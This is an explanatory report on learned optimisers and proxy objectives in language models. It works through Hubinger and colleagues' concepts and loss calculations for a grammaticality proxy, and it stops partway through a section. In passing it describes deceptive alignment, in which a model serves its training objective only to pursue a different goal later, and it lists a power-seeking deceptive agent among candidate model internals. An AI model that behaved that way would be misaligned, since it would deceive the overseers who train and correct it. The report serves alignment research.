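# Proxy objectives in learned optimisers and whether more training replaces them with prediction

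## Training objectives, learned optimisers and pseudo-alignment

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It is built from a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a stage called pre-training, developers tune these parameters until the network predicts well how passages in an enormous collection of writing continue. Nobody specifies how the network should make its predictions. The tuning finds some internal procedure that works, and AI safety researchers have asked whether that procedure might include a goal, and whether the goal would be prediction or a proxy, something that accompanies good prediction in the training text, such as grammatical correctness. A model that pursued a proxy could appear to be a good predictor on text that resembled its training data, but behave quite differently on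 text where pursuing the proxy no longer led to good predictions.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and certainty gives zero. The average over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss. The idea is older than neural language models. Claude Shannon had people guess how English texts continue to measure how predictable the language is, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) remark in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that language models are now trained on essentially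 the same task.

Gradient descent tunes the parameters. For each batch of text, it computes whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step directly raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows from the formula for the gradient that the other tokens lose probability only because the total must remain one. A training process's base objective is the quantity it optimises. For a language model in pre-training, the base objective is low prediction loss, which means giving the actual next token as high a probability as possible. This report calls this the prediction objective.

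No model can push the loss to zero, because writers have real choices about what to put next. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, compare two distributions: *p*, the probabilities with which human writers would continue a given passage, and *q*, the model's probabilities for the same passage. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[-\log q(w)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

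The left side is the average loss when the next token *w* comes from *p*. The term $H(p) = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$ is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, obtain the formula by writing *q* as *p* times *q*/*p* inside the logarithm and splitting the logarithm into a sum. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the same identity for whole documents. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

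Suppose that half of all writers would continue "She put the book on the" with "table", a quarter with "shelf" and a quarter with "floor". The entropy of this distribution is 1.5 bits, and a model reaches that expected loss only if it predicts these exact proportions. A model that swaps the probabilities of "table" and "shelf" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, and the extra 0.25 is the KL divergence. A model that puts all its probability on "table", the single best guess, has an infinite expected loss because it gives "shelf" and "floor" no probability.

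Excess loss is the amount by which a predictor's loss exceeds the text's entropy, the lowest loss possible on that text. If a proxy adds no excess loss, training has nothing to correct. Excess loss is hard to measure because a model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and Arora and Goyal stress that nobody can tell from the text alone how much of a given loss is excess. Human readers can sometimes tell. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", every reader knows that the councilmen feared violence. If a model is asked who feared violence and assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators, its loss is 1 bit, all of it excess.

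For text in general, researchers have to estimate the lowest achievable loss by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts this floor at about 0.593 bits per byte for models given 512 bytes of context. The best public model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so on these figures about 7 percent of its loss was excess. But the floor depends on context length. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss on web text keeps falling as models are given more preceding text, out to roughly 10,000 characters, with no plateau.

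The floor also doesn't reflect limits on computation. Cao and Vempala give the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Only one answer is correct, so the entropy of the answer is zero. But a model of any given size will fail at such prompts once the numbers are large enough. Some excess loss therefore remains however long the model is trained, and this loss isn't caused by a proxy objective.

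### Optimisers that training produces

The vocabulary for goals inside trained models comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss. When it trains a network, it is called the base optimiser. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", and the objective that guides its search is its internal objective, or "mesa-objective". A language model of this kind would compare candidate outputs internally and choose the one that scored best on its internal objective.

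A system is an optimiser only if it runs a search internally, whatever its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues class ordinary image classifiers with the bottle cap, because gradient descent has tuned them for low error and they do not, in general, search for anything. Evan Hubinger, the first author, defended this focus on inner workings in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP. A network with an internal objective and one that only follows rules of thumb can give identical outputs on all the training data and still act differently on new data, so predicting the new behaviour requires knowing which kind of network training produced.

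Programmers choose the base objective. They do not choose the internal objective, and gradient descent does not select for it directly either. Hubinger and colleagues put the relation like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and θ* for the parameter setting that training arrives at. A policy, π, is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and π_θ is the policy of the network with parameters θ. O_base is the base objective, which for a language model is the loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. O_mesa is the internal objective that θ encodes. 𝔼 denotes an expected value, and "arg max" means "the choice that makes the following quantity largest". The network uses the policy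 that scores highest on its internal objective, and training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective. O_mesa affects the result of training only through the policy, so if two parameter settings encode different internal objectives but yield the same policy, they get the same score and the base objective gives no reason to prefer either.

The equations assume an ideal case in which both searches find the true optimum. Real gradient descent makes small changes, which can alter the parameters that encode an internal objective. But the loss favours changing those parameters only so far as this would change the outputs. Many developers also use weight regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, which acts on the parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this kind of selection very coarse, since the penalty depends on the size of the parameters,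 whatever they encode.

In their toy example, a button switches on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else can switch it on. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so the training data contain the information that the lamp is what counts, but selection on behaviour doesn't use it. As Hubinger explained on AXRP, the agent that training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions, often simpler ones, among those that fit the data equally well.

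### Pseudo-alignment and proxy alignment

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is to reach red things will do just as well as one whose internal objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the first agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term pseudo-alignment for cases where a model performs well on the base objective in training but has a different internal objective. Robust alignment requires the internal objective to agree with the base objective on other data as well. A pseudo-aligned model's proxy can match the base objective perfectly on the training data, as redness does here, or match it closely and slightly reduce performance.

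In proxy alignment, a causal link in the training data ties the internal objective to the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues represent the task as a graph, with a node for each attribute and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Both objectives are nodes in the graph. Proxy alignment requires a node X upstream of both objectives, such that both increase when X does. (A node counts as upstream of itself.) The position of X determines the form of proxy alignment, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot whose programmers reward it for clean floors.

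In side-effect alignment, pursuing the internal objective advances the base objective as a side effect. For example, a cleaning robot's internal objective might be the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust back over the floor, it will do so to have more dusty floor to sweep.

In instrumental alignment, by contrast, the model pursues the base objective because doing so advances its internal objective. For example, a robot's internal objective might be the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot does that until it comes across a potted plant and finds that soil fills the bag faster. Unlike the sweeping robot, which needs no representation of cleanliness, the dust collector pursues the base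 objective for as long as that remains the best way to collect dust. Deceptive alignment is a special case of instrumental alignment in which a model serves the base objective in training because that helps a different goal later.

X can also be a common cause, separate from both objectives. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as the general case but give no robot example. Suppose the internal objective is the hum of the robot's motor. Running the vacuum cleaner across the floor produces both the hum and a clean floor, so the robot does its job until it discovers that it can get the same hum by running the motor in a cupboard.

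Approximate alignment is a different failure, in which the internal objective is an imperfect copy of the base objective because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. A robot with a slightly wrong standard of cleanliness would be approximately aligned, whereas the number of sweeps is a different quantity from cleanliness. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to have less approximation error, but say it is unclear how size affects the other forms of pseudo-alignment.

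"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes suboptimality alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves as intended because of a mistake. A robot whose internal objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean diligently if it wrongly represents cleaning as destroying the dirt, but it will stop cleaning if the error is corrected.

A model can predict badly without being pseudo-aligned. Its internal objective may be exactly the prediction objective, but it may not yet have learned enough about the world or the language to predict well. Such a model will also show excess loss, so high loss alone is not a sign of a proxy objective.

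### Proxies in the model and proxies in the loss

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they write a stand-in into the loss or the reward, and this is also called a proxy. Suppose the programmers had rewarded the cleaning robot for every gram of dust it collected, because dust is easier to weigh than cleanliness is to judge. A robot that emptied its bag onto the carpet and collected the same dust again would be doing what the base objective rewards, and the fault would lie with the programmers. The dust collector in the earlier example behaves much the same way, although its programmers rewarded clean floors. Hubinger and colleagues call the first case a problem of outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. They call the second a problem of inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the internal objective and the base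 objective.

Prediction is itself a proxy for what developers want. Developers rarely want continuations of web pages for their own sake. They want systems that answer questions and write code, and a perfect predictor of human writing would also reproduce human mistakes. This mismatch between the training objective and the developers' goals is an outer alignment problem. A model that learns a proxy for prediction has an inner alignment problem, which would exist even if prediction were exactly what developers wanted.

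The researcher Alex Turner objects to the strategy that often accompanies this division, which is to write a nearly perfect loss function and then get the AI to care only about optimising it. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Turner finds either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption in each step. His objection is to a plan for building safe AI, and it leaves open what objective, if any, a trained predictor has.

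Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect proxies early in training. Gradient descent improves a network piece by piece, and a new piece helps only if the pieces it relies on are already there. A network must model how its actions affect a proxy to pursue that proxy, and it may also need to model how the proxy affects the base objective to pursue the base objective. So a learned optimiser might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only afterwards, "possibly", become more robustly aligned. The argument is informal, and it does not address whether more training replaces a predictor's learned proxy, which is the most important question for a language model whose training continues over trillions of tokens.

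## Grammatical correctness as a proxy and what it costs in prediction loss

Whether more training would replace a proxy depends partly on how much the proxy adds to the loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) mentions grammatical correctness as an example of a proxy that a language model might optimise. The example is too vague to calculate a loss from, because a model can use grammar in several ways that lead to very different losses.

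### Knowing grammar, using it and maximising it

A model's internal states may encode whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this in 25 models. They averaged each model's internal states over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the direction from one average to the other to classify new sentences. They fitted this classifier on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tried it on 67 sets of sentences that each test a different point of grammar. It clearly beat chance on 13.4 percent of the sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. The classifier was not just detecting probable sentences, since its accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model when Li and Kim fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences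 and probable ungrammatical ones. These results don't show what a model optimises, because an excellent predictor would also need to encode grammaticality.

A model may also use grammatical heuristics. After "The dogs near the gate", for example, it might give "are" more probability than "is" because the subject is plural. These heuristics require no search, so a network made up only of them would not be a learned optimiser.

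A grammaticality maximiser is a learned optimiser whose internal objective is grammatical output. This objective is the grammatical proxy in the strict sense. For a passage *c*, let *A*(*c*) be the set of tokens that could come next in a grammatical sentence. The maximiser scores a probability distribution *q* by the total probability it gives to that set, and searches for the distribution with the highest score:

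$$S(q \mid c) = \sum_{w \in A(c)} q(w \mid c)$$

Every distribution that puts all its probability on tokens in *A*(*c*) gets the maximum score of 1. How the probability is divided among these grammatical tokens greatly affects the prediction loss without changing the score.

Finally, a grammar-only predictor takes from the passage only grammatical facts, such as "a bare verb must come next". It gives each token a probability equal to how often that token follows passages of the same grammatical kind. No predictor that uses only this information can have a lower expected loss, which makes it the charitable version of the proxy. But it falls short because it lacks information, so its objective could be prediction itself rather than a proxy.

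### An example with eight tokens

*Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses a sentence about a professor, cut off after "will", to illustrate the difference between grammatical information and the rest of the context. The word "will" indicates that a verb such as "be" or "teach" comes next, and "professor" makes "teach" more likely than "roar".

Suppose a simple language has eight candidate tokens to follow "The professor will": "teach", "cook", "roar", "fly", "teaches", "cooks", "roars" and "flies". Only the first four are grammatical, and their true probabilities are 0.85 for "teach" and 0.05 for each of the other three. Suppose also that the training text mentions professors, chefs, lions and pilots equally often, and that chefs, lions and pilots take their characteristic verbs ("cook", "roar" and "fly") with probability 0.85. The table compares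 five ways of assigning probabilities after "The professor will".

| Probabilities | Grammaticality score | Expected loss (bits) | Excess loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all eight tokens | 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| All on "cook" | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.97 on "cook", 0.01 on each other grammatical verb | 1 | 6.31 | 5.47 |
| Equal for the four grammatical verbs | 1 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
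| True probabilities | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

An equal guess gives the actual token a probability of one eighth, which costs 3 bits. The grammar-only predictor excludes the four wrong forms. It cannot use the subject of the sentence, and over all four kinds of subject each verb follows "will" a quarter of the time, since (0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.25. Its loss is therefore 2 bits. The best predictor also uses the subject, and its expected loss is

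$$0.85 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.85} + 3 \times 0.05 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

Grammar thus removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the subject removes another 1.15.

The last four rows all have a perfect grammaticality score, but their losses range from the lowest possible to infinite. A maximiser that settled on "cook" would do much worse than a blind guess over all eight tokens, even if it left a little probability on the other verbs. But a maximiser could also split the probability correctly, because its objective doesn't penalise that. So knowing that a model optimises grammaticality isn't enough to determine its loss. The loss is 1.15 bits if the model has only grammatical information to guide how it divides the probability, and divides it as well as that information allows.

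The grammar-only predictor does worse on average, but it does better on 15 percent of these sentences about professors. Its loss is 2 bits whether the next token is "teach" or "roar", while the best predictor's loss is 0.23 bits for "teach" and 4.32 bits for "roar".

### The general formula

The calculation works for any text. Let *W* be the next token, *C* the full passage before it, and *G* the grammatical information in that passage. The grammar-only predictor outputs *p*(*w* | *G*), the true frequency of each token given *G*. For any one passage, its excess loss is the KL divergence of this distribution from the true one. Averaging over passages gives

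$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(W \mid C)}{p(W \mid G)}\right] = H(W \mid G) - H(W \mid C) = I(W; C \mid G)$$

The term *H*(*W* | *G*) is the average uncertainty about the next token given only the grammatical information, and *H*(*W* | *C*) is the average uncertainty given the whole passage. Their difference is the conditional mutual information *I*(*W*; *C* | *G*), which is how much knowing the full passage reduces this uncertainty beyond what its grammar does. This equality relies on *G* being computed from *C*, so that *G* adds no information once *C* is known. In the example, the difference is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits.

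*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) explains why this quantity is natural. It measures the benefit of extra information by how far it lowers the best achievable expected loss, and requires that replacing the thing to be predicted with an equally informative summary never increases this benefit. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only conditional mutual information, up to a constant factor, meets this requirement. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for the log loss of a predictor that starts with no information, and the well-known result that processing an observation cannot add information to it. A grammatical summary of a passage therefore never allows better predictions than the passage itself, and it allows equally good ones only if the discarded details are useless for prediction.

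The size of the excess loss depends on what counts as grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, point out that a simple probabilistic grammar can encode that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs bark more than cats do. A grammar with finer categories can encode some of this. Jumelet and Zuidema used a procedure that split 96 grammatical categories into 718, and the finer grammar generated word sequences closer to those of real text. Such refinements can lower *H*(*W* | *G*) but never raise it. A grammar with a special category for things that dogs do would shrink the excess loss further, but few people would still call it grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema then trained language models on text that the grammar had generated. On such text, a predictor with complete knowledge of the grammar has no excess loss, so the excess loss depends on the text as well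 as on the predictor.

Only rough measurements exist for real text. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) compares two grammars learned from newspaper text with a small neural language model. The grammars reached perplexities (2 raised to the loss in bits per word) of 252.6 and 196.3, and the neural model reached 86.2, so the grammars were 1.55 and 1.19 bits per word worse. The gap would be wider with a modern language model and narrower with a better grammar. *Simple Hardware-Efficient PCFGs with Independent Left and Right Productions* (2023) cites a perplexity of about 170 for a scaled-up grammar of this type, and about 130 for a hidden Markov model, which is formally a restricted kind of probabilistic grammar. Some of the original gap therefore came from how the grammars were built and fitted. But the 2019 experiments also indicate that much of the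 missing information was in the preceding words, because perplexity came close to the neural model's once the choice of each word could depend on them.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured how much different parts of the context help prediction. They trained separate models with and without a given kind of information and compared the losses. They left the nearest words intact and edited only the 512 tokens further back. For predictions in the first 256 tokens after the edited stretch, deleting everything in it except the nouns removed only 20 percent of its benefit. Deleting everything except function words, such as "the" and "of", removed considerably more. Distant context therefore helps mainly through its content words, which a purely grammatical summary discards. The experiment did not test grammar within the sentence,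 where grammar matters most.

*Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015) also supports this. Its recurrent model became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, and slightly worse at function words, when it could also use preceding sentences. A grammar-only predictor should therefore lose most on content words. *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?* (2026), a study of eye movements, calculates the surprisal of a part of speech from the combined probability of all the words that belong to it. By this measure, the grammar-only predictor loses nothing on the part of speech in the professor example. After "The professor will", both it and the best predictor give bare verbs a combined probability of 1, which means zero surprisal. All 1.15 bits come from the choice among the verbs.

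### Typos, code and broken text

Every token in the example so far has been grammatical, but real text contains mistakes, and there the grammatical proxy conflicts with the prediction objective. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the writer expresses it correctly. An ungrammatical version of a common message can therefore be more probable than a grammatical version of a rare one. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", which is reasonable because Earth has only one moon. When Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from several collections, no score they derived from probability ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75 percent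 of the time. With pairs that differed in a single point of grammar, the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 80 percent of the time.

If a predictor gives every ungrammatical token zero probability, a single typo makes its loss infinite. Language models avoid this because they give every token some probability, and Hu and colleagues consider this desirable, since a model has to cope with ungrammatical writing. Suppose a grammar-only predictor reserves a small probability ε for the four wrong forms together and divides it equally. Its loss is then

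$$2 + \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ on a correct verb, and } \ \log_2 \frac{4}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ on a wrong form}$$

With ε at 1 percent, the loss is 2.01 bits on a correct form and 8.64 bits on a wrong one. If 1 percent of the verbs in the text are wrong forms, the average loss is 2.08 bits, only slightly above the 2 bits on clean text. With ε at 0.01 percent, the loss on a wrong form is 15.29 bits and the average rises to 2.13. Reserving some probability for mistakes therefore adds little loss if the amount is about right. A grammaticality maximiser, however, scores 1 − ε, so it does best by making ε as small as possible, whatever the text contains. A sentence with a wrong form is a distinguishing example, a training example on which the proxy and the prediction objective favour different outputs.

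Mistakes add far more to the loss when the vocabulary is realistic in size. The models in Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If a predictor spreads 1 percent of its probability equally over 100,000 ungrammatical tokens, its loss is 23.3 bits when one of them occurs. Spreading all its probability equally over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 17 bits. A good predictor does much better because mistakes follow patterns. In Hu and colleagues' model of errors, each further slip makes a string much less likely, so most ungrammatical sentences are close to a correct one. For example, "A moon emerge" is probably a slip for "A moon emerges". Predicting which slip will occur requires some idea of what the writer meant to say, which grammar alone does not supply.

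After a mistake such as "The professor will teaches", no continuation makes the sentence grammatical, so *A*(*c*) is empty and every distribution scores zero. All outputs are then equally good for a strict grammaticality maximiser until the sentence ends.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes misspellings as pervasive in online writing. Some are deliberate, such as a "wow" with extra letters for emphasis or a word disguised to get past a content filter. The paper also reports no agreed definition of a misspelling, so there is no single error rate to put into the calculation above. Still, *GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) collects more than 350,000 corrections of typos and grammatical errors from GitHub alone, in over 15 languages.

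Code is a larger problem for a proxy based on ordinary grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the composition of three documented training mixtures, and code makes up between 6.1 and 12.0 percent of each. In the mixture for the model OLMo 3, the figure is 7.1 percent, and another 12.6 percent consists of academic PDFs converted to text by software, which can garble words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three phases of training in which the share of code rises from 23 to 42 to 59 percent. If 7.1 percent of tokens are code and a predictor treats each of them as an error at 23.3 bits, these tokens alone contribute about 1.65 bits to the average loss per token. A more generous proxy would include the syntax of programming languages, but syntax may require a variable name without indicating which one, so the formula for excess loss applies again, with programming syntax as *G*.

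### Three meanings of "gap"

The Alignment Forum version of *Conditioning Predictive Models* refers to using additional training to eliminate the gap between proxies like grammaticality and the prediction task. "Gap" could mean three things here. A loss gap is excess loss on the training text, measured in bits. An objective gap is a difference between the model's internal objective and the prediction objective. A behaviour gap is a difference between the model's outputs on new text and those of a good predictor.

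Training can eliminate the excess loss without replacing the proxy objective with prediction. For example, a grammaticality maximiser could use a fixed table to assign probabilities to equally grammatical verbs. After "professor", the table gives "teach" 0.85 and the other three verbs 0.05 each, and it has similar entries for chefs, lions and pilots. On the error-free text of the example, the network outputs exactly the true probabilities. Its excess loss is zero, so gradient descent has nothing to correct, even though the network still searches for grammatical output.

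Adding mistakes to the training text does not guarantee a different objective either. Suppose 1 percent of the verbs are wrong forms and the network gives these forms only 0.01 percent of its probability. This adds about 0.05 bits of excess loss per verb, which training can reduce. Gradient descent could replace the objective with prediction, or it could leave the search as it is and add a correction afterwards that always moves 1 percent of the probability to the wrong forms. If the mistakes are random, both changes reduce the loss equally.

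These two solutions can behave differently on new text. Suppose an essay by someone learning English begins "The professor will teaches. The lion will roars. The chef will". A good predictor would use the repeated mistake to give "cooks" a high probability. The network with the fixed correction would still give all the wrong forms a combined probability of 1 percent. On new text with only occasional random mistakes, the two solutions' outputs would be indistinguishable despite their different objectives.

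Neither a high training loss nor bad predictions on new text prove that a model has a proxy objective. A network whose objective was prediction could also fail on the learner's essay if its training text contained no repeated mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that a model known only to have been trained on a prediction task "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training text.

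## The argument that further training removes proxies

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues list nine candidates for what a very capable language model might be doing internally. They reject four, including optimising a proxy, which they argue eventually gives way to prediction.

### The nine candidates

In the order of the Alignment Forum version, the candidates are:

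1. an agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss;
2. an agent that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run, and so might predict badly now to make later predictions easier;
3. a deceptive agent that is trying to gain power in the world;
4. a general inductor, which considers many processes that could be producing its data and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely each one is;
5. a predictive model of the world with a fixed notion of where its data come from, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022";
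6. a loose collection of heuristics;
7. a generative model of token transitions, which captures how tokens follow one another but not the world they describe;
8. a simulator that imitates one human at a time from a repertoire;
9. a proxy-aligned agent that optimises proxies such as grammatical correctness.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues then consider only models that do well enough in pre-training to generalise to other cognitive tasks at human level or above. They reject the collection of heuristics because predicting agents like humans should require some optimisation. They reject the model of token transitions and the simulator because a capable model has to predict the world as well as the writer. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a simulated writer without surroundings would have no definite behaviour. They reject the proxy-aligned agent because "such proxies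 should eventually yield worse performance than actual prediction".

The main text gives no further argument about proxies. In a footnote to the sentence, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say they find this kind of pseudo-alignment plausible early in training. But they think the prediction task is simple enough that further training should eventually be able to eliminate the gap between the proxy and the task. They present this as their opinion and cite no experiment or proof. The list isn't meant to be complete, since the paper version ends it with "etc."

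### Capable models and continued training

The sentence in the main text claims that no model at or above human level is a proxy-aligned agent. Its footnote makes a different claim, that a model with a proxy early in training can move to prediction with more training.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose ten training runs all produce a grammaticality maximiser early on. In nine of them the loss stops falling while the proxy is still there, and the tenth reaches human level with prediction as its objective. The claim about capable models is then true, because the only capable model has no proxy, but additional training failed to remove the proxy in the other nine runs. Conversely, training might move every model steadily towards prediction, but one might reach human level before losing its proxy.

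The claim about capable models depends on how far above the lowest possible loss a model can be and still be capable. Human-level performance on other tasks does not require perfect prediction. A grammar-only predictor, which is 1.15 bits above the lowest possible loss in the professor example, could not answer questions competently, because it uses only the passage's grammar. A proxy that raised the loss by a thousandth of a bit per token might make no noticeable difference to a model's abilities. Restricting attention to capable models therefore rules out crude proxies much more convincingly than subtle ones.

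### Four premises

The claim about continued training needs four premises, which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues do not set out separately:

1. The model optimises an internal objective, and this objective is a proxy.
2. Pursuing the proxy raises the loss on the training text.
3. Further training removes this extra loss.
4. It does so by putting prediction in the proxy's place.

The claim that capable models do not pursue proxies can hold even if further training would not remove a proxy. It follows if pursuing a proxy raises a model's loss too much for the model to reach human level.

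If a network consists only of heuristics, it has no internal objective, so the first premise is false and training has no proxy objective to replace. The network's grammatical heuristics could still fail on new text. There is little theory about when networks learn objectives. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a conversation with someone who expected learned optimisers to arise when training rewards the pursuit of goals, but not in networks like GPT that only learn to predict. Demski objects that "we have little to no idea when mesa-optimizers can arise".

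### Proxies that cost nothing or pay for themselves

In another footnote in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give a reason to think that proxies raise the loss. An agent predicts well only if good predictions serve its goal. They argue that an agent with a goal other than prediction must either sacrifice some performance or be deceptive, predicting well only to stay in the training process.

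The grammaticality maximiser with the fixed table is another possibility. It has no excess loss on error-free text and no plans concerning its training. Its good predictions are a side effect of how it breaks ties. Such a match between proxy and prediction is easy to construct for eight tokens, but much harder to achieve over trillions of tokens that include typos, code and every subject people write about. The argument is therefore plausible for crude proxies, but it gives little reason to expect excess loss from a proxy that agrees with prediction on nearly all of the training text.

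A proxy might also lower the loss by saving computation. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realise that doing so would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Training can likewise build useful proxies into a network, leaving it more computation for finding good outputs. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a network with limited computation might perform better with an imperfect proxy than with the base objective itself.

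A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so even the best predictor that its network could implement may have a loss well above the entropy of the text. That predictor is the right baseline for judging whether the model's proxy increases its loss. If the proxy does better than that predictor, switching to prediction would raise the loss.

A proxy seems less likely to save much computation in a language model than in an animal. A toe's effect on reproduction takes decades and passes through many intermediate steps, whereas the loss depends directly on the probability that the model gives the next token. Working out which tokens are likely is hard, but a proxy optimiser would have to do most of that work too to match a good predictor, so it would save only the rest.

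### Whether gradient descent can reach prediction

Gradient descent may fail to remove a proxy even if the proxy worsens performance. Hubinger and colleagues define reachability as how difficult it is for the base optimiser to find a given learned algorithm. Gradient descent makes small changes that each lower the loss, so it needs a path to the new algorithm along which performance improves almost all the way. An excellent predictor may be unreachable if all the networks similar to it predict badly. The path can improve less steadily if the training method is better at escaping settings where every small change raises the loss.

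Subprocess interdependence, in which a component helps only once others are in place, is one cause of poor reachability. In the professor example, a network that already knows the grammar can gain 1.15 bits by using the subject of the sentence. It has to carry information about the subject forward to the position after "will", and it has to use that information to favour the right verb. Let *a* be the strength of the first component and *b* the strength of the second, and suppose that only their product affects the output. The probability of "teach" after "The professor will" is then

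$$q = \frac{e^{ab}}{e^{ab} + 3}$$

and the other three grammatical verbs share the rest equally. If *ab* is zero, all four verbs get a probability of one quarter, as they do from the grammar-only predictor. The true probabilities require *ab* = ln 17, or about 2.83. With the loss *L* in natural units, its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b\,(q - 0.85), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a\,(q - 0.85)$$

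If *a* and *b* are both zero, both slopes are zero and gradient descent changes neither. If both are 0.01, each slope is about −0.006, a hundredth of what it would be if the other component had strength 1. Learning is very slow at first, then speeds up as each component makes the other more useful. Developers normally start training from small random values instead of zeros, so in this example interdependence delays the improvement but doesn't prevent it.

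Interdependence was also why Hubinger and colleagues expected proxies early in training. But their argument gives some reason to expect progress later. Once a network can model how its actions affect the proxy, modelling how the proxy affects the base objective becomes useful, and gradient descent can start to build that second model.

However, the useful addition need not change the objective. A grammaticality maximiser could learn how often real writers make mistakes and use this only to adjust its final probabilities. Adjusting the output can help from the first small step, whereas replacing the objective might require changing many parts of the search at once, and the network could predict worse until all the changes worked together. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser's outputs to eventually score highly on the training distribution. This supports the premise that training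 removes a proxy's extra loss, but it doesn't settle whether training also removes the proxy.

### Longer training, larger models and more varied text

"Additional training" could mean more steps, but developers often also increase the model's size and the amount and variety of text. These changes affect proxies in different ways.

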